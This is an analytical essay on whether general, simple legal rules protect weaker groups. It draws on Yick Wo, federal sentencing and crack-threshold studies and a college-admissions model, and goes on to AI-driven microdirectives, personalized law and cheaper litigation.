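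Gowder limits the argument in ways that exclude many of the people it might seem to help. On this account, law "helps preserve preexisting mass power, but does not create it." In ancient Athens, poor male citizens had the same legal rights as rich ones because their wealth, arms and ability to organize kept magistrates and the elite in check. Athens could enforce its law without women, slaves or resident foreigners, who had no power to insist on equal rights. Gowder describes American law before the abolition of slavery, and to a lesser degree under Jim Crow, as "the rule of law for whites only."

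Unequal law can also last a long time. If a ruler happens to obey the law voluntarily, nobody learns whether its supposed defenders would fight for it, and the state might survive for centuries. An elite that benefits enormously from a hierarchy may defend it through a minor crisis that would lead citizens to abandon an equal system they each only mildly prefer. Gowder's prediction has no deadline, so a long-lived caste system doesn't refute it, but the prediction also offers little comfort to people born into the lowest caste.

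### A simulated legal order

Gowder simulated how these forces interact among 1,000 ordinary citizens and 100 members of an elite, who divide 10,000 units of benefits from the law and 10,000 units of power. The citizens belong to between two and five groups. In each round, the elite can leave things as they are, seize all the benefits, or bribe some of the groups and seize the rest.

If the elite tries to seize anything, each citizen decides whether to revolt or give in, considering any bribe, the penalty for losing and how many others seem likely to resist. The revolt's chance of success equals the rebels' share of total power. Between rounds, power shifts at random between groups. A run ends when the elite succeeds or after 1,000 rounds. Gowder ran the simulation 201,000 times from random starting points, and the original legal order survived all 1,000 rounds in 88.5 percent of the runs.

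Unequal power among the groups of citizens was the most reliable predictor of collapse. Gowder attributes this to the elite being able to buy off one very powerful group more cheaply than several moderately powerful ones. As the argument predicts, legal orders also failed sooner when the law gave some groups much more than others. Inequality among individuals had no consistent effect.

Some other results fit the argument less well. Legal orders lasted slightly longer when groups that the law treated very badly also lost power faster. Gowder included this possibility with Black Americans in mind, since mass imprisonment and laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting have reduced their economic and political power. An unjust law may thus become more secure by weakening the people who would have resisted it. Legal orders also tended to fail slightly sooner when ordinary citizens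 as a whole received a larger share of the benefits, probably because an elite with a small share has more to gain by seizing everything.

Trust had almost no clear effect, which Gowder can't fully explain. This fits poorly with a theory in which people defend the law because they expect others to join them. Gowder's analysis accounted for about half of the variation in how long legal orders lasted when it included measures of how power was distributed. Without those measures, the other variables, including legal inequality, accounted for 4 percent.

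Gowder warns that only the direction of each effect is clearly meaningful, because the sizes depend on the formulas in the program. The simulated citizens look only one round ahead, and the elite has no internal conflicts. A more basic limit is that the citizens behave as the theory assumes people do, so the simulation can show whether the parts of the theory are consistent with each other but can't confirm that real states work this way. Gowder considers the simulation's support for the theory moderate.

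### What if the state does the punishing?

One objection is that stable legal orders usually rely on police and prisons. A fraudulent seller today fears a court judgment more than a boycott, and the court will act whether or not other customers care. If the state can punish people by itself, it is unclear why its rules would have to satisfy buyers, nobles or anyone else.

Hadfield and Weingast reply that law has often worked without a state monopoly on force. Ancient Athens had no specialized enforcement agency, and they also find legal order in medieval Iceland, among medieval European merchants, and in gold-rush California before it had a state government. These cases show that such orders can exist, but they are mostly small or specialized communities, so they are weak evidence about a modern country of fifty million people.

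Their other reply also applies to modern states. A government enforces its rules through police and soldiers, and someone has to make them obey the rules too. If the government uses more officials to supervise them, those officials also need supervision, and the cost may rise exponentially. Hadfield and Weingast therefore suspect that any order worth calling legal depends at least partly on ordinary people, including those who obey the law without compulsion.

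Gowder makes a similar argument about the US Supreme Court. When the Court rules that officials have broken the law, each citizen learns that others will probably see the matter the same way, and the officials comply because they expect voters to punish them if they don't. Gowder cites a worldwide study by Law and Versteeg, which found that a country's level of democracy is a better predictor of whether its government respects constitutional rights than a written provision for judicial review is. This fits the idea that courts depend on public support, although democracies differ from other countries in many other ways.

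Weaker parties would be in danger under a state that could enforce its rules alone. In a later paper, *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?*, Hadfield and Weingast argue that a regime relying entirely on central enforcement won't reliably keep its laws general, neutral or stable, because it doesn't need those qualities to win anyone's help. Such a regime might still have general laws, for example because its ruler likes them, but its subjects would have no way to insist on them.

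Ordinary people's cooperation may also protect them in some matters but not others. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Blogging the ARPS*, a response to the 2014 article, points out that fair courts can operate alongside official terror, as England's common-law courts did alongside the Star Chamber. Merchants who depend on the ordinary courts might defend their contract rights but do nothing for a dissident whom the government imprisons without trial. The post therefore reserves the term "rule of law" for places where officials have no such lawless power and corruption hasn't taken over the state.

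New technology can reduce the state's need for people's cooperation without any change in the law. Reviewing the later paper for the legal website Jotwell in 2016, Lisa Austin observed that investigators increasingly get their information from telephone and internet companies. Witnesses who think a law unjust can decline to come forward, but investigators can get their phone records anyway. If machines also did the work of police officers and soldiers, people would have even less cooperation to withhold.

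## Have weaker groups done better under simple rules?

San Francisco's Chinese launderers couldn't vote in the 1880s, and the officials who controlled their trade didn't need their support. The launderers ran about 240 of the city's 320 or so laundries, nearly all of them in wooden buildings. In 1880 the city made it a crime to run a laundry without the consent of its board of supervisors, unless it was in a brick or stone building. The ordinance was short, covered the whole city and did not mention race.

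Yick Wo had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years. The fire wardens had found its stoves and drying equipment safe, and the health officer had approved its drains. The supervisors still refused consent in 1885, and a police court fined Yick Wo $10, with a day in jail for each dollar unpaid. According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the supervisors also turned down some 200 other Chinese launderers but granted all but one of the petitions from people who were not Chinese. Police arrested more than 150 Chinese launderers and took no action against about 80 other laundries in wooden buildings. The city admitted all this and added only that those 80 laundries had no scaffolds on their roofs.

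The Court freed Yick Wo and another launderer, Wo Lee. It found that the ordinance gave the supervisors a "naked and arbitrary power" to refuse anyone without a reason, so even a fully qualified applicant had no grounds to challenge a refusal in court. It also held that a law fair on its face still denies equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand." This protection covered foreigners as well as citizens.

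The Court had already upheld a different laundry ordinance, which banned washing and ironing in public laundries in part of the city between ten at night and six in the morning. Nobody could grant exceptions, so every launderer in the area had to stop during those hours. Chinese laundries made up three-quarters of the trade, so if they were as likely as others to work at night, they bore about the same share of the burden. Equal treatment kept the city from singling them out, but the city could still regulate a business that was mostly theirs. This is a mild version of Hamowy's objection to general laws.

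The supervisors had made their bias unusually easy to prove. If they had refused 120 of the 200 Chinese petitioners and 20 of the 80 others, they could have cited a bad chimney or a blocked drain in each case, and a judge would have had to examine the laundries one by one. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a Maryland decision about a Baltimore ordinance that let one official order the removal of any steam engine in the city. The Maryland court warned that officials can easily hide favoritism and prejudice behind such a power. If a rule gives officials no power to refuse, nobody has to prove their motive afterwards.

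### When judges got their discretion back

A few hundred petitions in one city can't show how often discretion harms a weaker group. Federal criminal sentencing in the United States provides far more cases. The government restricted judges' discretion in 1987 and restored much of it in 2005, so sentences can be compared under more and less discretion.

Before 1987, federal judges could choose almost any sentence within wide limits. Congress then had a commission write sentencing guidelines, which place each crime at one of 43 levels and each defendant's criminal record in one of six categories. Trespass starts at level 4 and kidnapping at level 32, and details such as a weapon or a vulnerable victim can change the level. The final level and category together give a narrow range of months for the sentence. Courts may not consider race, sex or social class. The grid has 258 cells, so the guidelines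 are too complex to be a good test of whether simple rules protect people, but they are a better test of whether limiting discretion does.

In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Judges must still consult the guidelines but no longer have to follow them. In *Free at Last?*, Yang (2015) examined how racial gaps in sentencing changed after the ruling.

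Yang compared similar defendants in the same district courts before and after *Booker*, using about 900,000 cases from 1994 to 2010. Before the decision, Black defendants received sentences about 2.5 months longer than white defendants with the same offense level, criminal record and other recorded characteristics. After it, the gap grew by 1.9 months, or more than 75 percent, though allowing for statistical uncertainty the increase was probably between 0.6 and 3.2 months. An increase of 1.9 months is about 4 percent of the average sentence, which was around 50 months. The gap between Hispanic and white defendants did not clearly change.

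Courts assign cases to judges at random, so differences between judges in the same court should reflect the judges and not their cases. Yang matched about 60 percent of the cases since 2000 to a judge. The sentencing gap between Black and white defendants grew more among judges who joined the bench after *Booker*, even when Yang accounted for which president had appointed them. Judges who joined earlier may have kept following the guidelines out of habit.

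Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, reached the opposite conclusion. They object that most studies compare defendants for whom the guidelines recommend the same sentence, although that recommendation depends on earlier decisions. Suppose a prosecutor mentions a Black defendant's gun but overlooks the gun of a white defendant who did the same thing. The guidelines will recommend different sentences, and a study that relies on them will treat the two as having committed different crimes.

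Starr and Rehavi therefore compared men arrested for the same offense. They also looked for a sudden jump in the gap right after *Booker*, because a gradual change over several years could have many other causes. They found no jump, and the gap may have narrowed slightly. Their estimate for 2003 to 2009 as a whole also shows no growth, though it is imprecise. The US Sentencing Commission, using the older method, had reported that the gap quadrupled over those years, from 5.5 to 23.3 percent.

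The choice of comparison doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Yang still found an increase of 2.6 months when comparing defendants by the offense at arrest. Timing might explain some of it. In Yang's data, the gap widened most after late 2007, when the Supreme Court told appeals courts to defer more to trial judges, so a study looking for a jump in early 2005 would miss that change. But it is hard to tell whether a change that appears three years later came from *Booker* or from something else. The evidence that freeing judges hurt Black defendants is therefore mixed.

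Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, go further and conclude that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparities. They attribute much of the later increase in disparities to mandatory minimums, which *Booker* left in place. These laws set the shortest sentence a judge may give for certain crimes.

An invented example shows how giving judges more freedom could widen the racial gap in sentences even if every judge treated everyone alike. Suppose the guidelines recommend 11 years for each of 100 Black and 100 white defendants, but judges consider 7 years enough. Prosecutors have charged 30 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones with crimes that carry a ten-year minimum. If the guidelines are binding, everyone gets 11 years and there is no gap. If they are advisory, judges give 10 years to the defendants who face the minimum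 and 7 years to everyone else. The average falls to 7.9 years for Black defendants and 7.45 for white ones, a gap of more than five months. Both groups get shorter sentences, but white defendants benefit more because fewer of them face the minimum.

Yang adjusts for whether a charge carried a mandatory minimum, but makes the same adjustment for the entire period. This may not fully account for a minimum that mattered little while the guidelines were binding and a great deal afterwards.

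### Who decides which rule applies?

The example assumes that prosecutors bring these charges against Black defendants more often. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, tested whether they do so in comparable cases. They linked records from four federal agencies to follow 36,659 Black and white men from arrest to sentence. The men's cases reached federal prosecutors between 2006 and 2008, and the main sample left out drug and immigration cases.

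When Rehavi and Starr compared Black and white men with the same arrest offense, criminal record, age, education and court district, most of the difference in sentence length disappeared, but a gap of about 9 percent remained. Prosecutors brought charges with a mandatory minimum against 7.5 percent of white men and would have brought them against 12.4 percent of comparable Black men, whose odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times as high. That difference in charging could explain more than half of the remaining gap in sentences.

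Prosecutors can do this lawfully because many crimes overlap and many facts are open to interpretation. If police find a gun in the car a man used to get to a burglary, a prosecutor can claim that the burglary was a crime of violence and that the man carried the gun during it, which would add at least five years to his sentence. A more lenient prosecutor can ignore the gun and charge only the burglary. About 97 percent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so juries rarely decide whether the harsher description was right.

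The arrest record might miss real differences between the crimes. Where Rehavi and Starr had written descriptions of the arrest, adding details such as weapons or child victims did not shrink the gap. Criminal records were missing in some cases, but even extreme assumptions about them left a gap of 5 to 11 percent. These checks can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and Starr and Rehavi say their findings do not prove discrimination.

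A mandatory minimum is a simple rule that removes nearly all of a judge's discretion to give a lower sentence, but someone still has to decide whether a case falls under it. Critics of mandatory sentencing have long argued that taking discretion away from one office shifts it to another, which Starr and Rehavi call the "hydraulic discretion" theory. This shift can leave a defendant worse off, because a judge has to explain a sentence in open court, while a prosecutor usually doesn't have to explain a charge.

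### The 280th gram

Prosecutors used this power around a precise threshold after the law on crack cocaine changed. Until 2010, a federal defendant responsible for at least 50 grams of crack faced a minimum of ten years. The Fair Sentencing Act raised that threshold to 280 grams and set a five-year minimum starting at 28 grams, so reaching 280 grams doubled the minimum sentence from five years to ten.

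A sharp threshold encourages people to plan around it. In 1983 the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook warned against a rule of prosecuting every sale of more than 50 grams of cocaine and no others. Easterbrook wrote that such rules have arbitrary consequences, familiar to tax lawyers, because people change their behavior to exploit the gaps. In tax, the people who do this usually have good advisers. A drug dealer could do the same by carrying 279 grams where the threshold is 280.

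But the government can also exploit a threshold. At sentencing, prosecutors can count amounts that informants describe, in addition to the drugs that police seize, or hold one member of a group responsible for everything the group sold. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, looked for signs of this in about 50,000 crack cases from 1999 to 2015.

Before 2010, 280 grams had no special meaning, and only about one case in 200 fell between 280 and 290 grams. After the change, the share of cases in that range rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white ones. The data included only 544 white defendants from after the change, so Tuttle tested how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. A difference that large appeared in 6 of 500 simulated samples.

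The extra cases seem to have come mostly from below the threshold. A fall in the share of cases between 50 and 280 grams can account for roughly 80 percent of the increase, though the estimate is rough. Before 2010, recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically for white defendants and for Black and Hispanic defendants, so Black and Hispanic defendants probably didn't simply have amounts closer to the new threshold.

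Tuttle then looked for who was responsible, and found no sign in drug seizures, surveys of drug use or state court records that dealers or police had changed what they did. The pattern did appear in prosecutors' case files, where 20 to 30 percent of prosecutors accounted for it. The racial difference was larger in states where people more often searched the internet for a racial slur, a rough measure of racial hostility. Tuttle takes this correlation as suggestive evidence of prejudice, though it can't show what any individual prosecutor was thinking.

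In 2013 the Supreme Court raised the standard of proof for facts that trigger a mandatory minimum and, in cases that go to trial, left those facts to the jury. The ruling kept the 280-gram threshold as simple as before but made it harder to push a case over it. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams then fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014–2016.

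Tuttle finds that the 2010 reform still shortened sentences overall and narrowed the racial gap, although the prosecutors' response weakened its effect.

### Harm that nobody has to administer

A rule can burden one group more than others even if every official applies it honestly. Before the 2010 reform, a ten-year minimum sentence applied at 50 grams of crack but at 5,000 grams of powder cocaine. The rule didn't mention race, but about 83 percent of the crack defendants in Tuttle's data were Black and fewer than 8 percent were white, so the harsher treatment of crack fell mostly on Black defendants.

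Discretion helped some of these defendants. The guidelines also treated crack far more harshly than powder, and in 2007 the Supreme Court allowed judges to give shorter sentences if they disagreed with that policy. A judge could now decide that the rule was too harsh for the person in court. Officials with discretion can show mercy as well as prejudice, and people who face a harsh rule have more to gain from mercy than people who face a mild one. This is an argument for standards that is easy to overlook after reading about Yick Wo's case. However, the mandatory minimums stayed in force, so judges could not use this discretion to go below the minimum that Congress had set.

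After the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited states from denying people the vote because of their race, several Southern states adopted literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The tests formally applied to everyone, but slavery and poor schools had left many Black citizens unable to read, and local officials could give harder questions to those who could read.

A strict literacy test would also have disqualified many white voters, so in 1910 Oklahoma exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1866, and their descendants. Few Black Americans could vote anywhere on that date, so the exemption covered white families almost exclusively without mentioning race. In *Guinn v. United States* in 1915, the Supreme Court struck down both this "grandfather clause" and Oklahoma's literacy test because the two were so closely connected.

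The clause exempted the favored group from a burden that otherwise applied to everyone. It was also very simple, and officials could apply it without discretion, using only a date and a family tree. Like Pennsylvania's law for "cities of the fifth class," it used a general description that the lawmakers knew would fit the people they had in mind.

### What a simple rule leaves out

The prosecutors and voting officials in these cases had discretion to act on prejudice, or wrote it into the rule. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simple rules can hurt a disadvantaged group even when the person using them is honest and cares only about picking the best candidates. Their argument is a mathematical proof about decisions such as hiring, lending and college admissions.

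Suppose a college has 200 applicants, half from well-funded schools and half from poor ones. How well each applicant would do at the college depends only on their grades and the quality of their essays, but students from poor schools have had less chance to earn good grades or learn to write well.

| Grades | Essay | True score | Applicants from well-funded schools | Applicants from poor schools |
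|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Weak | Weak | 20 | 10 | 40 |

The college has 50 places. To keep things simple, it ignores the essays and holds a lottery among the 100 applicants with strong grades. On average, the students it admits have a true score of 75, and 15 of them come from poor schools.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that for any simple rule, some more complex rule does better on both goals. Here the college could first admit the ten applicants from poor schools who have strong grades and strong essays, then hold the lottery for the other 40 places. The average score rises to 76.7, and about 19 students come from poor schools. The new rule does at least as well as the simple one on both goals, however many places the college has.

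Under the second theorem, a college that ignores essays gains a reason to consider which school an applicant attended. If the college reads the essays, the school's name adds nothing, because two applicants with the same grades and the same quality of essay have the same score. If it ignores them, the school helps predict what the essay would have shown. Among applicants with strong grades, those from well-funded schools average 77.1 and those from poor schools average 70, so a college that ignores essays and cares only about scores would fill all 50 places from the well-funded schools.

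| How the college fills 50 places | Average true score | Students from poor schools |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75 | 15 |
| Grades, with the best applicants from poor schools first | 76.7 | 19 |
| Grades, with the school as a clue | 77.1 | 0 |
| Grades and essays, ignoring the school | 90 | 10 |

The proofs assume that group membership does not affect the score once every other feature is known, and that both groups include applicants of every type. They also assume that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with each step up in score, as it does in the first table. A rule counts as simple if it sorts people by some features, ignores the rest, and so lumps together at least some people with different scores. It must also give each set of people it lumps together the true average of their scores. Kleinberg and Mullainathan rule out coincidental ties between averages,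 which tiny changes to the numbers would remove.

In the last row of the second table, reading everyone's essays and ignoring their schools raises the average score to 90 but admits only 10 students from poor schools, fewer than the lottery does. Students from poor schools did better under the rule that placed ten of them ahead of forty other applicants with equally good grades and essays. That rule helped them by treating the two groups differently, so the first theorem gives little reason to think that replacing a simple general rule with a complex general rule would help a disadvantaged group. It does give a reason to think that a well-designed exception in the group's favor would help.

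The model also assumes that the college knows the true averages and uses them honestly. Someone who wanted to keep out students from poor schools could mark down their essays, much as a prosecutor can raise the drug weight in a case. The lottery among applicants with strong grades would be harder to manipulate, an advantage the theorem does not account for.

The second theorem has some support from the labor market. "Ban-the-box" policies are meant to help people with convictions by prohibiting employers from asking job applicants whether they have a criminal record. In a large field experiment that Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in employer callbacks grew significantly where such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers used race as a clue once they could no longer ask about records. If so, the policy hurt Black applicants who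 had no record and could no longer show it.

### Simplicity, generality or limits on discretion?

Simplicity did little to protect anyone in these cases. San Francisco's two laundry ordinances were about equally short, and the one the Court struck down differed mainly in letting the supervisors grant or refuse consent. Limiting that discretion protected Yick Wo. The supervisors could have tried again by banning every laundry in a wooden building. That would have closed nearly all the Chinese laundries, but also 70 or 80 belonging to other people, who had more influence at city hall. The rule's generality would then have protected the Chinese launderers, but only as long as the city wanted to keep the other laundries open.

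In Oklahoma, requiring a general rule protected Black voters, because the Court would not let the state keep a literacy test that exempted nearly all white families. If the state had kept the test without the exemption, illiterate white voters would have had the same reason as Black voters to oppose it. But local officials would still have graded the test, and they could have passed one person and failed another for the same answer. Applying the test to everyone would therefore have offered little protection unless the officials' discretion was also limited.

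The sentencing guidelines use a grid of 258 cells, which is not simple, so if they protected Black defendants, they did so by limiting judges' discretion. The mandatory minimums were much simpler but probably made matters worse, because they restricted judges and left prosecutors free to choose who would face them. Stronger proof requirements, which limited prosecutors, seem to have helped at the 280-gram threshold.

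In the college example, students from poor schools get 15 of the 50 places instead of none only if the college is forbidden to use an applicant's school as a clue. That ban is a form of generality, and ignoring the essays gives the college a reason to break it.

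## What happens when machines make complex rules cheap?

A federal judge can find a defendant's place among the 258 cells of the sentencing grid in a few minutes. A computer could search 258 million cells faster, so a sentencing commission would no longer have to keep the grid readable and could add the defendant's age, debts, job and schooling. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that much of the law will become more detailed in this way.

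In the future that Casey and Niblett describe, lawmakers state a goal and machines translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios." When someone faces a choice with legal consequences, the machine sends them the command that fits. This command, called a microdirective, tells the person exactly what to do, as a rule does, but it also fits the circumstances, as a standard is meant to. Casey and Niblett expect that lawmakers will no longer have to trade the clarity of rules against the flexibility of standards.

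Each command would be simple, but the code behind it would be more complex than anything a legislature has written, because it would draw a distinction wherever two situations called for different behavior. People who received the commands would never see those distinctions. Penney and Schneier's essay *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives a present-day example of such a command, the takedown notice under American copyright law, which tells a website to remove a particular item.

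### One driver's speed limit

Suppose a legislature replaces its speed limits with the single goal of minimizing the combined cost of accidents and lost time. A cleaner drives to work before dawn in a car whose sensors detect worn tires, and the dashboard shows a limit of 40 miles per hour. The cleaner doesn't have to read a statute or work out how much the tires matter. In the future that Penney and Schneier imagine, the system also detects when someone ignores a directive, and prosecutors use that as evidence, although nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions.

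To arrive at 40, the system needed a value for an hour of the cleaner's time. If an hour is worth w dollars, a mile driven at v miles per hour costs w/v dollars in time. Suppose the expected accident cost per mile is kv² dollars, where k is 0.00008 for a car with new tires and twice that for a car with worn ones. The total cost per mile is lowest when v is the cube root of w/(2k). With these invented numbers, the limits depend heavily on the value the system assigns to time.

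| Driver | Tires | Limit if time counts at the driver's wage | Limit if everyone's hour counts as $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner earning $20 an hour | Worn | 40 | 45 |
| Cleaner earning $20 an hour | New | 50 | 57 |
| Surgeon earning $60 an hour | New | 72 | 57 |

If the formula values time at each driver's wage, the surgeon may drive at 72 and impose about 42 cents of expected accident costs per mile, while the cleaner with worn tires must stay at 40 and imposes about 25 cents. No clause mentions surgeons, and the same formula binds everyone, including the governor. To give surgeons a higher limit by statute, legislators would have to write it in a line that voters could read. Here the privilege comes from one number in a formula, and anyone who wanted to keep it could argue about how to value time without mentioning surgeons.

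### Would personal rules favor weaker parties?

The same technology could also favor the cleaner. In *Personalized law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) propose replacing uniform laws with rules that vary from person to person. Courts now ask what a reasonable person would have done, but under this proposal each person would have their own "reasonable you" rule. Skilled doctors would face a higher standard of care, and the most vulnerable consumers and employees would get stronger protection.

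In a lecture on the book, Ben-Shahar (2022) also gave the example of fines that rise with income. A flat fine of $200 is 10 percent of a month's pay for someone who earns $2,000 a month and 1 percent for someone who earns $20,000. A fine of 5 percent of monthly pay would be $100 for the first person and $1,000 for the second.

Ben-Shahar told the University of Chicago Law School (2022) that "uniformity and equality under the law is a myth." *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, a chapter of the book, argues that if people differ in what they need and deserve, a just system should treat them differently. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2022) supports the idea with Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals."

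This is a serious argument for complex rules. A poor defendant may be better off with a fine tailored to them than with the same fine as everyone else, just as students from poor schools did better in the earlier example when the college made an exception for them. But a system that can identify vulnerable consumers to protect them can also identify them for other purposes, and the outcome depends on the goal lawmakers give it.

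Ben-Shahar and Porat describe personalized law as a precision tool that would serve whatever goal the lawmaker chose. Eidenmueller (2022) disagrees in *Why Personalized Law?*, arguing that it fits most naturally with utilitarianism, the view that policy should maximize total well-being. The speed formula is utilitarian because it adds up everyone's costs regardless of who bears them. This objection isn't decisive, since lawmakers can still build in equality by counting every hour as $30. But they would have to insist on it against opposition from surgeons and anyone else who would do better if people's hours were valued differently.

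Data can also carry past injustice into personalized rules. According to the post on Oxford Law Blogs, personalized law must not classify people as more dangerous merely because of discriminatory policies toward them. If police have stopped more cars in one neighborhood, its residents will have longer records of violations. A system that learns from those records may give them lower speed limits, which are easier to break, and their records will then grow even longer.

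Weaker parties would also find it hard to prove that the system had treated them unfairly. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, and that personalization makes it harder for people to enforce their rights together. Yick Wo could show that Chinese launderers were treated differently from the rest. Under personalized law, each launderer would have received a different command for a different combination of reasons, and none would have expected to be treated like the others.

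On the other hand, investigators could test a machine in a way that nobody could test San Francisco's supervisors, by submitting the same laundry's application twice with only the owner's name changed, and repeating this a million times. This would expose crude discrimination, as long as the government gave outsiders access to the system. It would work less well against a system that ignored names but used neighborhood, customers and working hours, which can reveal almost as much as a name.

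In lending, finer distinctions can divide a disadvantaged group. In a hypothetical town, a lender adds a charge to each loan to cover expected losses, which are 2 percent for safer borrowers and 12 percent for riskier ones. At first the lender can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, 5.5 percent. Then a better model lets it charge safer borrowers 2 percent and riskier ones 12 percent.

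| Neighborhood | Safer borrowers | Riskier borrowers | Average charge before | Average charge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 80 | 20 | 5.5% | 4% |
| Poorer | 50 | 50 | 5.5% | 7% |

The poorer neighborhood pays more on average, although half its borrowers pay 3.5 points less than before. The better model is fairer to them because they had been paying for their neighbors' risk. The other half pay 6.5 points more. So the finer rule helps some poor borrowers and hurts others, and those it hurts are probably the ones who can least afford to pay more.

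### What happens to the pressure toward simple rules?

Complex rules cost money to learn, and removing that cost would help weaker parties more clearly than removing any other reason for keeping rules simple. In the earlier example of the storage tanks, small operators gained nothing from the detailed charges because finding out which charge applied to them cost too much. With a free AI adviser and a cheap way to test the tank, they would gain as much as the large firms.

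Making rules easier to draft doesn't favor weaker parties in the same way. A machine can write a tax break for racehorse owners as quickly as a hardship exemption for widows. If enforcers all relied on the same tamper-proof record, they would no longer need crude rules to act together. And a government whose machines detected every breach would need fewer witnesses and police officers, so it would have less reason to offer those people rules they liked.

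Better prediction weakens the veil of uncertainty. In the valley with the shared dam, a family preferred general rules unless it expected to be in the majority more than five-eighths of the time. Suppose 60 percent of families will end up in the upstream majority, but nobody knows which. Every family puts its chance at 60 percent and votes for general rules. Then a company gives each family a forecast that is right 70 percent of the time. About 54 percent of families are told they will live upstream, and they raise their estimate to 78 percent. These families now oppose general rules and can outvote the rest.

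The forecasts don't have to be very good to change families' minds, although the families in this example start close to that point. A family's fortunes over fifty years may remain unpredictable however powerful the computer, so a constitution that takes effect only after several decades might still attract votes from people who expect to be on top next year.

Cheaper lobbying could help either side. In Mahoney and Sanchirico's model, the fixed cost of lobbying kept the blaster's thousand neighbors from lobbying. If AI agents wrote everyone's petitions for free, all the neighbors would petition, and the blaster's request would hardly affect the average request.

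But the fixed cost of lobbying would have to fall extremely far before the neighbors found it worthwhile to object. In the model, a person with s at stake on each unit of care can gain at most s²/2 from lobbying, before subtracting the fixed cost. The blaster, who saves 0.5, can gain at most 0.125, while a neighbor, who loses 0.001, can gain at most 0.0000005. If the fixed cost fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the stake needed to make lobbying worthwhile would fall from about 0.45 to about 0.045. People in many small trades would therefore start asking for exceptions long before the neighbors objected.

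A constitutional ban on special laws could still block such requests, but machines would make the ban easier to evade. Pennsylvania's judges saw through the law for "cities of the fifth class," but a machine could disguise a special law much better. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have more than eight billion possible combinations of answers, enough in principle to distinguish every person on Earth. A computer could search millions of respectable-sounding criteria, such as commuting distance and the age of a boiler, for a combination that happened to cover only one group. Judges might find it very hard to recognize that combination as a pretext.

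In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson defends general law partly on these grounds. Dickinson argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to serve the best-organized companies, and that long-standing general laws on harm, fraud and contract can already deal with most new problems. These laws apply to everyone, "politically favored or not." One of Dickinson's examples of a technology-specific rule is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify that their users are at least 18. Small competitors found compliance impossible or too expensive, and one, Bluesky, stopped operating in the state.

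AI might weaken that example by making it easier for a small company to comply with complex rules. Dickinson also argues, following Hayek, that legislators can't collect the local knowledge that detailed rules require, but sensors and AI might collect some of it. AI does less to weaken the argument about organized interests. Even so, Dickinson's general laws often take the form of standards, which judges interpret case by case, so they protect only people who can afford to bring a case.

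### Cheaper readers and cheaper lawsuits

A smart reader is software that reads a contract for an ordinary person and points out what matters. It ought to help the weaker side more, because a landlord's lawyer already understands the lease and a tenant doesn't. Suppose a lease contains 20 unfair clauses that cost the tenant $50 each, and the landlord will drop any clause the tenant notices. Without help, the tenant notices none and loses $1,000. A smart reader that catches 90 percent of them reduces the loss to $100.

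The landlord has software too, and if it writes 300 such clauses instead of 20, the same reader misses 30 of them and the tenant loses $1,500, more than before either side had AI. To keep the loss at $100, the reader would have to catch more than 99 percent of the clauses. The assumption that the landlord will drop a clause is also optimistic, because a tenant who understands every word may still have to sign if every landlord in town offers the same terms.

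Courts can limit this contest by refusing to enforce unfair clauses, provided people can afford to go to court. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) expects AI to make both contracts and lawsuits cheaper. Cheaper drafting reduces disputes because contracts settle more questions in advance, but cheaper lawsuits increase them because people have less need to settle everything beforehand. Thompson thinks the overall effect on the number of disputes is uncertain but expects a larger share of them to go to trial.

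In Thompson's example, Quincy buys a used van from Genevieve, it breaks down, and he wants compensation. Suppose $2,000 is at stake, and Quincy puts his chance of winning at 60 percent while Genevieve puts it at 40 percent. He will settle for anything above his expected award minus his legal costs, and she will pay anything up to her expected loss plus her legal costs. The figures here are invented, and the last column assumes they settle halfway between those two amounts when they can.

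| Quincy's legal costs | Genevieve's legal costs | Least he will accept | Most she will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,800 | Settle for $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $200 | $900 | Settle for $550 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,800 | Settle for $1,450 |
| $100 | $100 | $1,100 | $900 | Trial |

If only Genevieve has cheap legal help, Quincy gets about half of what he would get if both faced high costs. He does much better if only he has it. So the effect on weaker parties depends on whether they get tools about as good as those of the people they have to sue, and at about the same time.

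If both get them, more cases reach court. Thompson expects this to change the law on accidents and other harms fastest, because the people involved usually have no contract that could have settled the matter. New cases give judges more chances to correct old rules, which could help people those rules disadvantage. But overloaded courts may respond by raising filing fees or restricting who can sue. A higher fee would deter Quincy more than it would deter a company that buys vans by the hundred.

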